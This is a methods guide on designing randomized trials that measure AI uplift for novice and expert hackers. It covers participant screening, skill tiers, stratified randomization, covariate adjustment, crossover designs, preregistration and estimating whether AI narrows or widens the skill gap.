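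This is weak support for screening by personality. In a sample of 61, the best of 50 useless items would typically correlate at about 0.3 with the test scores by chance, nearly as high as the correlation between Cedar Bunny and progress. The researchers chose items because they predicted the scores, so they could also expect the resulting clusters to differ in those scores. The five items would need to predict scores in a new group of people before anyone relied on them. They also predicted test scores rather than performance in the attack, which the test predicted only moderately. Oh and colleagues call their study exploratory and suggest the traits only as an auxiliary indicator of skill.

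A second analysis, *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025), found no sign that such traits distinguish more skilled hackers from less skilled ones. Among 33 of the GAMBiT participants, the Expert and Open divisions did not differ significantly on any of four psychological scales. Traits did predict which techniques people used. For example, people who scored higher on reflective thinking scanned less and moved between machines more. Division did not predict technique use, and Kim and colleagues suggest that among skilled people, thinking style may influence tactics more than expertise does.

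The analysis can't support that comparison. In the model, each trait could affect each technique differently, but division could only raise or lower a person's total activity. If experts had scanned less and exploited more, the model's results could have failed to show it.

The links with individual techniques are also weakly supported, and someone's choice of technique doesn't show how good they are at hacking. The counts varied 3.64 times as much as the model assumed. In this kind of model, that makes standard errors too small and the results look too certain, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests more cautious. A common correction multiplies the standard errors by √3.64, or about 1.9. None of the 12 reported links between a trait and a technique would then be statistically significant, but the overall evidence for two of the four traits would remain.

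In *The Tularosa Study*, a larger study by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 132 professional red teamers (people who attack organisations' systems with permission) spent two days attacking simulated networks, some of which contained decoy machines. All but six also agreed to take tests of reasoning, memory, creativity and personality. Compared with groups from earlier studies, the red teamers were more conscientious, less indecisive and keener on difficult problems. They did not differ significantly from college students in abstract reasoning or working memory.

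These comparisons show how red teamers differ from other people, but researchers running a trial need to know which red teamers are better at hacking. If nearly all red teamers enjoy difficult problems, that trait won't help researchers separate them by skill. The comparison groups also differed in age and occupation, so conscientiousness may have more to do with holding a professional job than with hacking. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expected the traits to correlate with performance, but their paper reports no such correlations. A follow-up, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, compares attackers' progress with and without decoys and warnings about deception, rather than between attackers with different traits.

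Researchers running trials currently have no good reason to measure hacking skill with psychological questionnaires, but the questionnaires may help explain why equally skilled people use AI differently.

### Accepting either a certificate or a test pass

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* proposes mixed screening, in which researchers use certificates to identify skilled people quickly and a skills test to find those who have no certificate. In the simplest version, OSCP holders skip the test and everyone else has to pass it.

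Suppose 200 people pass the initial questionnaire, and 50 of them hold the OSCP. As in GAMBiT, 73% of those asked to take the test complete it. Among those who complete it, 95% of OSCP holders and 60% of the others pass.

| Screening rule | Certified people admitted | Uncertified people admitted | Total | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate only | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Test for everyone | 35 | 66 | 101 | 35% |
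| Certificate or test | 50 | 66 | 116 | 43% |

Mixed screening admits the most people and saves 50 of them from taking a long test. It is also much fairer than requiring a certificate, which many capable people lack. But it still favors certified people, because only uncertified people have to find time for the test. In this example, about 40 of the 150 never complete it, and people with demanding jobs or caring responsibilities may be less likely to do so. Paying people for their time would help, though it would also attract more false applications.

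The proposal suits studies like GAMBiT, which need people who are skilled enough to attempt a difficult attack. It is less suitable for sorting people into skill tiers. In GAMBiT, certificate holders got further than non-holders, even though all the non-holders had passed the test. An "expert" tier that admitted people by either route would therefore contain two groups with different average skill. If one arm got more certificate holders, it would have an advantage unrelated to AI. Researchers can prevent this by recording how each person qualified and balancing the two groups across arms.

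Certificate holders who skip the test also have no score, so researchers can't rank them or compare them with people who qualified through the test. As a compromise, they could give everyone the same few challenges, perhaps 30 minutes' worth, and require only uncertified people to take the full test. The short version would be less precise, but it would score everyone on the same scale.

GAMBiT finished recruiting by early 2025, before the jump in CTF results that Kearns and colleagues found in 2026. Anyone who adopts mixed screening now should supervise the screening test as closely as OffSec supervises its exam, because a novice who used AI to pass the test would be classified as an expert in the trial.

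## Turning scores into skill tiers and assigning participants

Before assigning participants to arms, researchers may have several indicators of each person's skill, such as a certificate, a self-rating and a pre-test score. They need to turn these into something they can balance between the arms. If they also want to compare novices with experts, they have to set cutoffs between skill tiers.

### Combining several measures into one score

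The simplest way to combine measures is to put them on a common scale and average them. For each measure, researchers subtract the group's average from each person's result and divide by the standard deviation. If participants solve six pre-test challenges on average, with a standard deviation of 3, someone who solves nine gets a score of +1. If the same person rates their own skill at 4, where the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, their self-rating score is −0.5. Averaging the two gives a combined score of 0.25.

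Combining two measures helps most when they don't overlap much. If their correlations with performance are r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other is r₁₂, the average of the two has a correlation with performance of:

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 × (1 + r₁₂))

In GAMBiT, holding the OSCP correlated with progress at roughly 0.39, and the Cedar Bunny test score at 0.34. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* doesn't give the correlation between the two, but the p-value below 0.001 for the difference in test scores between people with and without the OSCP implies at least about 0.4. If it was 0.45, the combined score would correlate with progress at 0.43 and explain about 18% of the variation, compared with 15% for the certificate alone. If it was 0.9, the combined score would do slightly worse than the certificate alone.

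Researchers could give the better measure more weight, but this usually gains little. In the example with a correlation of 0.45, the best weights would explain less than half a percentage point more of the variance than equal weights. Estimating weights from a small pilot could easily make the score worse. If researchers have good data from an earlier trial of the same task, they can use the method that *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) proposes for medical trials. They fit a model to the earlier data that predicts the outcome from everything known about a participant beforehand, then use each new participant's prediction as a single "prognostic score".

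If the trial's task is an attack chain, averaging scores across skills can put specialists in the wrong tier, as in the earlier example. Researchers can instead estimate each person's chance of completing each step and multiply those chances.

### Where to put the cut-offs

One option is to classify participants as experts if they meet a fixed standard, such as solving eight of 15 pre-test challenges, and as novices if they don't. Researchers can then compare results across trials that use the same test and standard, because "novice" means the same thing in each. However, they can't control how many volunteers qualify for each tier. If only ten of 100 volunteers reach the standard, each arm of a two-arm trial will have about five experts, too few to support strong conclusions about that tier. Researchers can set a quota for each tier and keep recruiting until both are full, though this may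 take a long time.

A fixed standard for experts doesn't necessarily define novices clearly. In the Meta study described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, everyone who didn't qualify as an expert counted as a novice, regardless of job role. A novice tier defined this way can include both people who know nothing about security and people who defend networks for a living.

Splitting the sample at its median gives tiers of equal size, but what the tiers mean depends on who volunteers. A median split would label many professionals "novices" at a hacking conference, and could label a beginner "expert" in an introductory university course. Researchers also can't calculate the median until everyone has taken the test, which is a problem if people join over several months. A short test may not allow an even split either. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition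 and obesity research*, divided 612 people by their scores on a nine-point health literacy test, and 69% were in the lower group.

Cut-offs can also correspond to types of attacker. The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues was meant to inform the UK government about lower-skilled attackers, so its tiers were "novices" and "technical participants", with no tier for elite hackers. Researchers could describe what each type of attacker can do, such as running a published exploit unchanged, adapting one that doesn't work, or finding a new flaw, and then choose pre-test challenges that require each ability. This makes the results easier for policymakers to use. But nobody has given such a pre-test to a representative group of criminals, so the match between a score and a type of attacker rests on expert judgement.

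Researchers can assign people within narrower skill bands than they use to report results. For example, they could assign people within four bands and then report the lower two as "novices" and the upper two as "experts".

### What a cut-off throws away

Dividing people into two tiers treats everyone in a tier as equally skilled. With a cut-off at 50, people who score 49 and 51 are in different tiers, while people who score 51 and 95 are in the same one. A person's tier therefore predicts their performance less well than their score does. The table shows how much of the squared correlation with performance remains, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that performance rises steadily with them.

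| Division | Share of squared correlation kept |
|---|---|
| Top fifth and everyone else | 49% |
| Two equal tiers | 64% |
| Three equal tiers | 79% |
| Four equal tiers | 86% |

A score that has a correlation of 0.7 with performance explains 49% of the variation in performance. Splitting participants into two groups at the median score reduces this to 31%, so researchers lose over a third of the benefit of measuring the score.

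The loss can be much greater if performance doesn't rise steadily with the score. In the study by Morera and colleagues, health literacy explained 8.8% of the variation in how accurately people read food labels, but only 2.0% after the split. Accuracy rose with health literacy among people with low scores and levelled off around a score of 6 or 7, where the researchers had put the cut-off. The same could happen with a hacking pre-test if the difference between zero and three solves matters much more than the difference between eight and eleven.

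A cut-off can also hide differences in how much people benefit from AI. In a second study of 586 people, Morera and colleagues found that the relationship between restrained eating and fruit and vegetable intake depended on body mass index. They detected this with the full scores, but not in any of three analyses that split people into groups. A trial that tests whether uplift depends on skill level is looking for the same kind of pattern.

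Kahan, Rushton and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates*, show that the way a trial adjusts for a continuous measure can affect its conclusion. They reanalysed data from 192 patients with infections around the lungs, some of whom had received a combination of two drugs. The p-value for the drugs' effect was 0.07 without adjustment for the size of the patient's fluid build-up, 0.06 with patients split into two groups by size, and 0.03 with adjustment for the exact size.

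Researchers can avoid most of this loss by using tiers to assign people and the full score to analyse the results. Kahan and colleagues expect this combination to be statistically valid if the analysis correctly models the shape of the relationship between score and outcome, but they would like to see more research on it. They recommend fitting a flexible curve where a straight line might be wrong. A trial with 40 people, however, may have too little data to estimate a complicated curve.

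### Assigning 40 people in permuted blocks

In stratified randomization, researchers assign people to arms separately within each tier. The usual method is the permuted block, a short list with an equal number of places in each arm, in random order. A block of four has two places in the AI arm (A) and two in the control arm (C), in one of six possible orders: AACC, ACAC, ACCA, CAAC, CACA or CCAA.

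Consider a trial with 20 novices and 20 experts. Software picks one of the six orders at random for the first four novices, then picks again for the next four, and so on. It keeps a separate list for the experts. The result might look like this:

| Block | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAAC | AACC |
| 2 | ACAC | CACA |
| 3 | CCAA | ACCA |
| 4 | ACCA | CAAC |
| 5 | ACAC | CCAA |
| Total in AI arm | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

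Each arm gets ten novices and ten experts whatever orders the software picks, so the 12-to-8 imbalance that produced a false uplift of 10 points in the first section can't occur. If 22 novices and 18 experts join instead, the last block in each tier will be half full. The two people in that block will be in the same arm a third of the time, which gives that arm two more people from the tier than the other arm.

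The main weakness of permuted blocks is that staff can sometimes predict the next assignment. In an AI trial, everyone can see who has the AI. Someone who knows that each block has four places can always work out the last assignment, and can work out the third if the first two were the same. This makes a third of the assignments predictable. A recruiter who knows that the next expert will get the AI could class a promising borderline applicant as an expert, or delay enrolling a weak one. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, therefore advises against small fixed blocks. It recommends varying the block size at random and keeping the details from anyone who enrols participants.

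*Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* argues that varying the block size still leaves too much risk of selection bias in trials that stratify by recruitment site. A better safeguard is to record each person's tier permanently before the software reveals their arm. If everyone starts on the same day, researchers can assign them all at once, so nobody can use earlier assignments to predict later ones.

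### Why more tiers can mean worse balance

Stratifying a small trial on many variables can leave most groups too small to fill a single randomization block. For example, researchers might divide 40 people by hacking skill, experience with AI tools, whether they are students or professionals, and whether they take part remotely. With two categories for each variable, this makes 16 groups with an average of 2.5 people. If people are spread across the groups at random, about 12 of the 16 groups will have too few people to fill a block of four.

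Each unfilled block can leave an imbalance between the arms, and these imbalances add up. With only two skill tiers of 20 people each, both arms get the same number of experts. With 16 groups, the numbers typically differ by about 2.7, compared with about 4.5 if researchers toss a coin for each person. Stratifying on three more characteristics therefore loses over half of the improvement in skill balance gained by stratifying on skill alone.

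Researchers don't have to stratify on every important characteristic, because they can adjust for the others in the analysis (*A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials*, 2024). For a trial with 40 people, two or three skill tiers are probably enough.

Stratification matters less in larger trials, because chance imbalances between arms tend to be smaller. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, suggests that measures to balance the arms are most useful in trials with fewer than about 200 participants, though they can help in larger trials too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends blocks within strata for any trial with fewer than 500. The higher threshold makes sense for trials that compare skill tiers, because a trial of 300 people may include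 only 40 experts.

### Matched pairs and minimization

If researchers have everyone's score before the trial starts, they can use matched pairs instead of tiers. They rank the 40 participants by score, pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and toss a coin to decide who in each pair gets the AI. This balances the arms across the whole range of skill, whereas with two tiers, most of the strongest experts could still end up in the same arm.

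If one member of a pair drops out, an analysis that compares people within pairs has to discard both. With 20 pairs and a 15% chance that any given person drops out, a trial would lose 5 or 6 pairs on average. Groups of four people with neighbouring scores, two in each arm, are less vulnerable to dropout because a group can lose one member and still have someone in both arms.

Minimization is designed for trials in which people join one at a time. For each new participant, software counts how many people in each arm share their characteristics, such as expert skill, frequent use of AI tools or remote participation, then favours the arm with fewer.

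| Participants so far | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 | 4 |
| Frequent AI users | 5 | 6 |
| Remote participants | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 15 |

The control arm has the lower total, so the software assigns the new participant to it with a high probability, such as 80%. The remaining 20% chance of joining the other arm makes the assignment harder to predict. Minimization balances each characteristic separately, so it avoids 16 tiny groups but doesn't guarantee balance on combinations of characteristics. For example, the arms could have equal numbers of experts and equal numbers of frequent AI users, while one arm has most of the experts who often use AI.

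There is little evidence that either minimization or permuted blocks gives more accurate results than the other. *How to Balance Prognostic Factors in Controlled Phase II Trials* compared them in simulations based on data from two small cancer trials, and neither came consistently closer to the original results. Researchers can therefore choose between them mainly for practical reasons.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
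|---|---|---|
| Permuted blocks in a few tiers | Rolling recruitment or a single start date | Staff may predict assignments |
| Matched pairs | Single start date, with all scores known | Each dropout can cost two people |
| Minimization | Rolling recruitment, with several characteristics to balance | Software must track every assignment |
| Simple randomization, then adjustment | Large trials with either kind of recruitment | Small trials can be badly unbalanced |

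### Correcting for skill in the analysis

The last method in the table is to assign everyone by a virtual coin toss and correct for skill afterwards. This correction is called covariate adjustment, a covariate being any characteristic measured before assignment. In its simplest form, researchers use regression to estimate how much performance rises with each point on the pre-test. They then subtract the part of the difference between the arms that is due to skill:

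adjusted uplift = raw uplift − (rise in performance per pre-test point × difference in average pre-test score)

If the AI arm scored 12 points higher than the control arm in the trial and 4 points higher on the pre-test, and each pre-test point predicts half a point in the trial, the adjusted uplift is 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 10 points.

Adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. Fisher (2023), in *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment*, gives the variance of the estimated effect in a trial with N people split equally between two arms:

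variance = (4σ² / N) × (1 − ρ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the skill score and the outcome. Without adjustment, the variance is 4σ²/N, so adjustment multiplies it by 1 − ρ². This is equivalent to increasing the number of participants from N to N / (1 − ρ²). The table shows the results for a trial of 110 people. The last column gives the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), assuming power would be 80% without adjustment.

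| Correlation with performance | Variance left | Equivalent number of participants | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.344 (Cedar Bunny) | 88% | 125 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 147 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 216 | 98% |

A score as good as Cedar Bunny increases the effective sample by about 13%, while a score with a correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles it. The formula assumes that AI helps everyone equally and that the outcome is a continuous measure, such as points.

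Adjusting for covariates often improves precision only modestly in real trials. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 medical trials with 29,094 participants. Adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes but only 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. This difference is a reason to score hacking trials by how far people get, as well as whether they finish. Shao and colleagues also found that simple regression with a few covariates chosen in advance did as well as or better than more complex methods, especially in smaller trials, and that machine learning gave no extra precision.

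Stratification and adjustment work well together. If baseline scores have a correlation of 0.7 with trial outcomes, assigning people within two equal tiers and accounting for those tiers reduces the variance to about 69% of its original value, while adjusting for the full score reduces it to 51%. Stratification still helps in small trials because it prevents severe imbalances, which adjustment can correct only with some loss of precision.

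### Why the analysis must include the tiers

Researchers who stratify by skill must also account for the tiers in the analysis. A standard comparison of two arms includes uncertainty from the chance that one arm received more experts than the other. Stratification removes this source of error, so the standard comparison overstates the uncertainty.

In the first section's example of a useless AI, experts solve the task 60% of the time and novices 10%. With ten experts and ten novices in each arm, an analysis that ignores the tiers gives the uplift a standard error of 15.1 percentage points. The correct figure is 12.8, because only variation within the tiers can now affect the result. Reducing the standard error that much by recruiting would take 38% more participants. An analysis that ignores the tiers could therefore miss a real effect that the trial had enough participants to detect.

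This mistake was common in medicine. According to *Model-Robust Inference for Clinical Trials that Improve Precision by Stratified Randomization* (2019), a review of 65 trials published in major journals in 2010 found that 41 had balanced their arms on patient characteristics, but only 14 of those adjusted for the characteristics in the main analysis.

### Using each person as their own control

In a crossover trial, each person works once with AI and once without. Researchers compare each person's two results, so stable differences in skill between people cancel out. If the two results have a correlation of r across people, the variance of the estimated uplift is 2σ²(1 − r) / N, where σ² is the variance of results in each condition and N is the number of people. With a correlation of 0.5, this is a quarter of the variance in an unadjusted trial with separate arms, so 40 people give as much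 precision as 160. Each person does twice as much work, but this is often easier than finding 120 more hackers.

The order of the two tasks matters because people improve with practice. Suppose participants solve 30% of challenges without AI or practice, AI adds 20 percentage points, and practice on the first task adds 10 points to the second. Half of the participants use AI on the first task, and the other half use it on the second.

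| Order | First task | Second task | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with AI | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| With AI, then without AI | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Average | | | 20 points |

The average is correct because practice raises one group's estimate as much as it lowers the other's. In the Meta study, the hour with AI always came second, so practice would have made the AI look more useful and tiredness would have made it look less useful. Participants also faced different challenges in the two hours, so any difference in difficulty could have affected the result.

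*SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for online experiments on hackers' cognitive biases. For each bias, the researchers wrote two similar challenges and made a version of each with and without a psychological trigger. Two groups of participants received the trigger and no-trigger versions in opposite orders. Even so, challenges meant to be similar may not be equally hard. In an analysis of one pair, the choice of challenge had a statistically significant effect on how long people pursued the vulnerable route, while the trigger's effect fell just short of significance. An AI trial should therefore also vary which challenge people do with the AI.

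Changing the order doesn't prevent carry-over, which occurs when the AI affects how people perform after they lose access to it. If people who start with AI learn techniques from it that add 8 points to their second task, they will solve 48% instead of 40%. Their measured uplift falls to 2 points and the average to 16. Medical researchers can often wait for a drug to leave the body, but people don't reliably forget a hacking technique after a week. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) notes that many software engineering papers don't mention carry-over.

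Carry-over may also differ between tiers, since novices have more to learn from the AI. A crossover trial would then underestimate uplift more for novices than for experts, which could hide a real difference between them. Crossover trials are therefore best for short tasks that teach little, while separate arms are safer for long attack chains. Researchers who want to compare tiers still need to measure skill before a crossover trial, because each person's two results show how much AI helped them but not which tier they belong in.

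### What to preregister

Researchers can influence a trial's result by choosing the cut-off after seeing the data. If the AI seems to help everyone equally with a cut-off at eight solves, but seems to help "novices" more with a cut-off at six, researchers can easily find a reason to prefer six. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a set of guidelines for cancer research, explains that searching for the cut-off with the smallest p-value biases the results, unlike splitting at a percentile chosen in advance.

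Preregistration prevents this by recording the plan publicly, with a date, before the trial begins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was a preregistered trial, so the practice is feasible for research on dangerous uses of AI. For a hacking trial, the entries on skill might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measures | Number of solves on a supervised test with 15 challenges; certificates recorded but not used for tiers |
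| Cut-off | Novices solve 0–7 challenges, experts 8–15 |
| Tier sizes | 60 novices and 60 experts; recruitment to each tier stops when it is full |
| Assignment | Permuted blocks within each tier |
| Missing scores | No assignment without a completed test; one retest allowed after a technical failure |
| Main analysis | Regression on arm, tier and number of solves |

The plan should give the exact cut-offs, but researchers should keep the block sizes in a separate, restricted document, as *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises. They should also state whether they chose the tier sizes to compare the tiers or only to balance the arms, since comparing tiers takes a much larger sample.

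Researchers need a rule for missing scores because scores are often missing for reasons related to skill. Counting a missing score as zero would put an expert whose connection failed in the novice tier. If the tiers depend on a completed test but researchers also want to adjust for a self-rating that some people skipped, they can keep everyone in the analysis by replacing missing ratings with the average, as Shao and colleagues did with missing baseline data. They should calculate one average for the whole trial, not one for each arm, so that the replacement values don't create a difference between the arms.

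Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, for example if too few experts apply. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends documenting and justifying such changes as they happen, and separating planned analyses from exploratory ones. Researchers who have to lower the expert cut-off from eight solves to seven should report the results for both cut-offs and state which one they chose in advance.

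## Estimating whether AI narrows or widens the skill gap

For each task, a trial with two skill tiers measures how often novices and experts succeed with and without AI. To find out whether AI narrows the skill gap, researchers compare the uplift for novices with the uplift for experts. The difference is simple to calculate, but the estimate is much less certain than that of the average uplift. Whether the gap appears to narrow or widen can also depend on whether researchers measure uplift in percentage points or as a ratio.

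### The interaction model

The standard model for this comparison is:

Y = a + bT + cS + dTS

Y is performance, such as the share of people who solve the task. T is 1 for people with AI access and 0 for the control arm. S is 1 for experts and 0 for novices, so the product TS is 1 only for experts with AI. Suppose novices succeed 20% of the time without AI and 45% with it, while experts succeed 70% of the time without AI and 80% with it.

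| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | a = 20% | a + b = 45% | b = 25 points |
| Experts | a + c = 70% | a + b + c + d = 80% | b + d = 10 points |
| Gap between them | c = 50 points | c + d = 35 points | d = −15 points |

The last coefficient, d, is the interaction. It is the experts' uplift minus the novices' uplift, which is also the change in the gap between them. AI narrows the gap (skill levelling) if d is negative and widens it if d is positive.

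AI can narrow the gap without helping anybody. If novices stayed at 20% and experts fell from 70% to 55%, perhaps because they trusted bad advice, d would also be −15. Researchers should therefore publish all four success rates, not just the interaction.

With the coding above, b is the uplift for novices only (25 points), but it is easy to misread as the average uplift across two equal tiers (17.5 points). If researchers code novices as −0.5 and experts as +0.5, b becomes the average and d stays the same. A reader's comment on Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a hospital study that mistook the effect in one group for the average effect. Its results suggested that leadership affected learning from safety incidents in small hospitals and had roughly no effect in large ones. According to the comment, the researchers concluded that leadership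 mattered everywhere, only more so in small hospitals.

### Why separate tests for each tier mislead

A common shortcut is to test the uplift in each tier separately. A statistically significant result for novices but not for experts doesn't show that AI helps novices more, because this can happen even when the two uplift estimates are identical.

Suppose a trial has 80 novices and 20 experts, and both tiers show an uplift of 25 points. If individual results have a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error of the uplift is about 11 points for novices and 22 for experts, because there are fewer experts. The novices' uplift is significant (p = 0.025) and the experts' is not (p = 0.26). But d is zero, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped one group more than the other.

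The correct method is to estimate d and its uncertainty directly. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is √(11.2² + 22.4²), or 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for d therefore runs from −49 to +49 points, which is too wide to show either that the tiers differ or that they are similar. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that interaction tests in medicine can give a false sense of consistency, because few trials are large enough to detect an interaction.

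Gelman and Stern (2006) named the mistake in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It can occur even when the p-values are far from the threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second, yet the two estimates are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they came from two tiers of equal size, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.28.

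Medical researchers have known about interaction tests for decades but often haven't used them. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* cites four reviews of published trials, in which the share of trials that reported a formal interaction test ranged from 6% to 43%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using interaction terms rather than separate tests for each subgroup.

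### Wider in percentage points, narrower in ratios

Even a trial with no sampling error can support opposite conclusions about the skill gap, depending on how the gap is measured. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 20% and experts' from 60% to 80%, the difference between the groups grows from 55 to 60 percentage points, but the ratio of experts' rate to novices' falls from 12 to 4.

| Measure | Novices | Experts | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
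|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +15 | +20 | 55 points | 60 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 4 | 1.33 | 12 times | 4 times |
| Odds ratio | 4.75 | 2.67 | 28.5 times | 16 times |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.84 | 0.50 | 2.4 times | 4 times |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance gives odds of 4. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. For novices, that is 0.25 ÷ 0.0526, or 4.75.

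All four rows correctly describe the same results. The gap widens in percentage points, from 55 to 60, but narrows in both success ratios and odds ratios. It also widens when measured by failure ratios, since AI halves the experts' failure rate but cuts the novices' by only a sixth.

White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, give an example from a trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Scans reduced the share of babies who had any hip treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors strongly suspected a problem, and from 32% to 28% when they moderately suspected one. The difference in effect between the groups was not significant when the researchers compared ratios of treatment rates (p = 0.14), but was highly significant in percentage points and in odds ratios (p < 0.001 for both). For surgery, a rarer outcome, the groups' rates were closer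 together and all the tests gave similar results.

The choice of scale matters most when the groups start far apart, as novices and experts nearly always do. It matters less if AI helps one group and harms the other. For example, if novices rose from 5% to 20% while experts fell from 60% to 50%, the gap would narrow on every scale. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a psychology paper, calls interactions "removable" if they appear or vanish depending on the scale.

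The same problem affects measurements of time. If AI cuts novices' time from 100 minutes to 70 and experts' from 20 to 12, novices save more minutes (30 against 8), but experts save a larger share of their time (40% against 30%).

### Which scale answers which question

Percentage points measure how many more attacks would succeed. If novices and experts each made 1,000 attempts, the AI in the table would add 150 successful attacks by novices and 200 by experts. Multiplying these numbers by the damage per successful attack gives the added harm. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, explains that public health researchers, who also want to know where intervention would prevent the most harm, generally prefer this scale.

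Ratios show how much a known problem would grow. If novices already cause $5 million of damage a year and their success rate quadruples, the damage rises to $20 million, assuming the number of attacks and the damage per successful attack stay the same. Ratios also determine how novices' share of successful attacks changes. If novices and experts each make 1,000 attempts, that share would rise from 50 of 650 (8%) to 200 of 1,000 (20%). A police force deciding whether to prepare for more amateurs needs this figure, even though experts gained more in percentage points.

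Ratios are also convenient for attack chains because they multiply across independent steps. If AI doubles the chance of completing one step and multiplies the chance of completing the next by 1.5, it triples the chance of completing both.

Odds ratios are harder to explain to policymakers, but they come closest to measuring a change in ability. In the Rasch model described earlier, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals a person's ability minus the task's difficulty, so the logarithm of the odds ratio is the ability that AI in effect adds. In the table, AI adds 1.56 units for novices and 0.98 for experts, which narrows the gap in effective ability from 3.35 units to 2.77.

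Researchers should choose the main scale before they see the results. White and Elbourne recommend the one on which they would expect the groups to have equal effects, and then using the interaction test to check that expectation. Suppose researchers expect AI to raise experts from 60% to 80%. Each idea of an "equal" effect implies a different result for novices who start at 5%:

| What AI does equally for both tiers | Expected success rate for novices with AI |
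|---|---|
| Multiplies success rates by 1.33 | 7% |
| Multiplies the odds by 2.67 | 12% |
| Adds 20 percentage points | 25% |
| Halves the failure rate | 53% |

A result of 20% would be better than expected in the first two cases and worse in the last two. An agent that can solve the task by itself half the time, whoever is using it, could plausibly halve the failure rate. A common odds ratio suits a chatbot that has the same effect as a fixed amount of extra skill.

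This approach works well for deciding whether one overall result applies to everybody, but a government assessing risk should use the scale that answers its particular question. Reporting a second scale takes little extra work, and *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* notes that epidemiology guidelines suggest giving both differences and ratios. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses the arguments for each. Readers who have all four success rates can calculate whichever measure they need.

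### How many participants the comparison needs

Estimating an interaction takes far more people than estimating an average effect. Suppose a trial has N participants in two equal tiers, with half of each tier in each arm. If σ is the standard deviation of individual results, the standard errors are:

average uplift: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

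The average uplift is estimated by comparing two groups of N/2 people. The interaction is estimated from four groups of N/4 people, and the chance error in each adds to the total, so its standard error is twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many participants. Detecting an interaction as large as the average uplift therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times.

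The table applies this to a trial with an average uplift of 20 points and σ = 50 points, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. Detecting the average uplift with 80% power takes 196 people.

| Uplift for novices | Uplift for experts | Size of interaction | Participants for 80% power | Power with 196 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 196 | 80% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 784 | 29% |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 3,136 | 10% |

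The fourfold figure in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* corresponds to the middle row. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early studies set precedents for the field. That threshold would raise the required sample from 784 participants to about 1,330.

Gelman (2018) explains why 10% power is worse than it sounds. In the last row of the table, the true difference is only 10 points, but an estimate has to exceed 28 points to reach significance. The few significant estimates will therefore average about 35 points, more than three times the true difference. In about a quarter of all trials with this power, significant or not, the estimate will point in the wrong direction.

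Readers of Gelman's posts questioned the assumption that an interaction is half the size of the average effect, and Gelman agrees that it is only a starting point. In AI trials, the interaction may well be larger. If an AI agent raised novices from 10% to 100% and experts from 60% to 100%, as in the first section's example, detecting the 50-point difference in uplift would take at most about 125 participants. Smaller differences are harder to detect. With 110 participants, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a trial with σ = 50 has 80% power only if the tiers' uplifts differ by at least about 53 points.

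Unequal tiers increase the required sample size further. To match the precision of an equal split, a trial needs 56% more people if only 20% of participants are experts, and nearly three times as many if only 10% are. Researchers who can find plenty of novices but few experts will therefore gain little from recruiting more novices.

Covariate adjustment and crossover trials (see the previous section) can make the estimate more precise without adding participants, though carry-over can bias comparisons between tiers in a crossover trial. If the sample is still too small, researchers can publish the average, standard deviation and number of participants for each tier in each arm, so that a later analysis can combine them with results from other trials.

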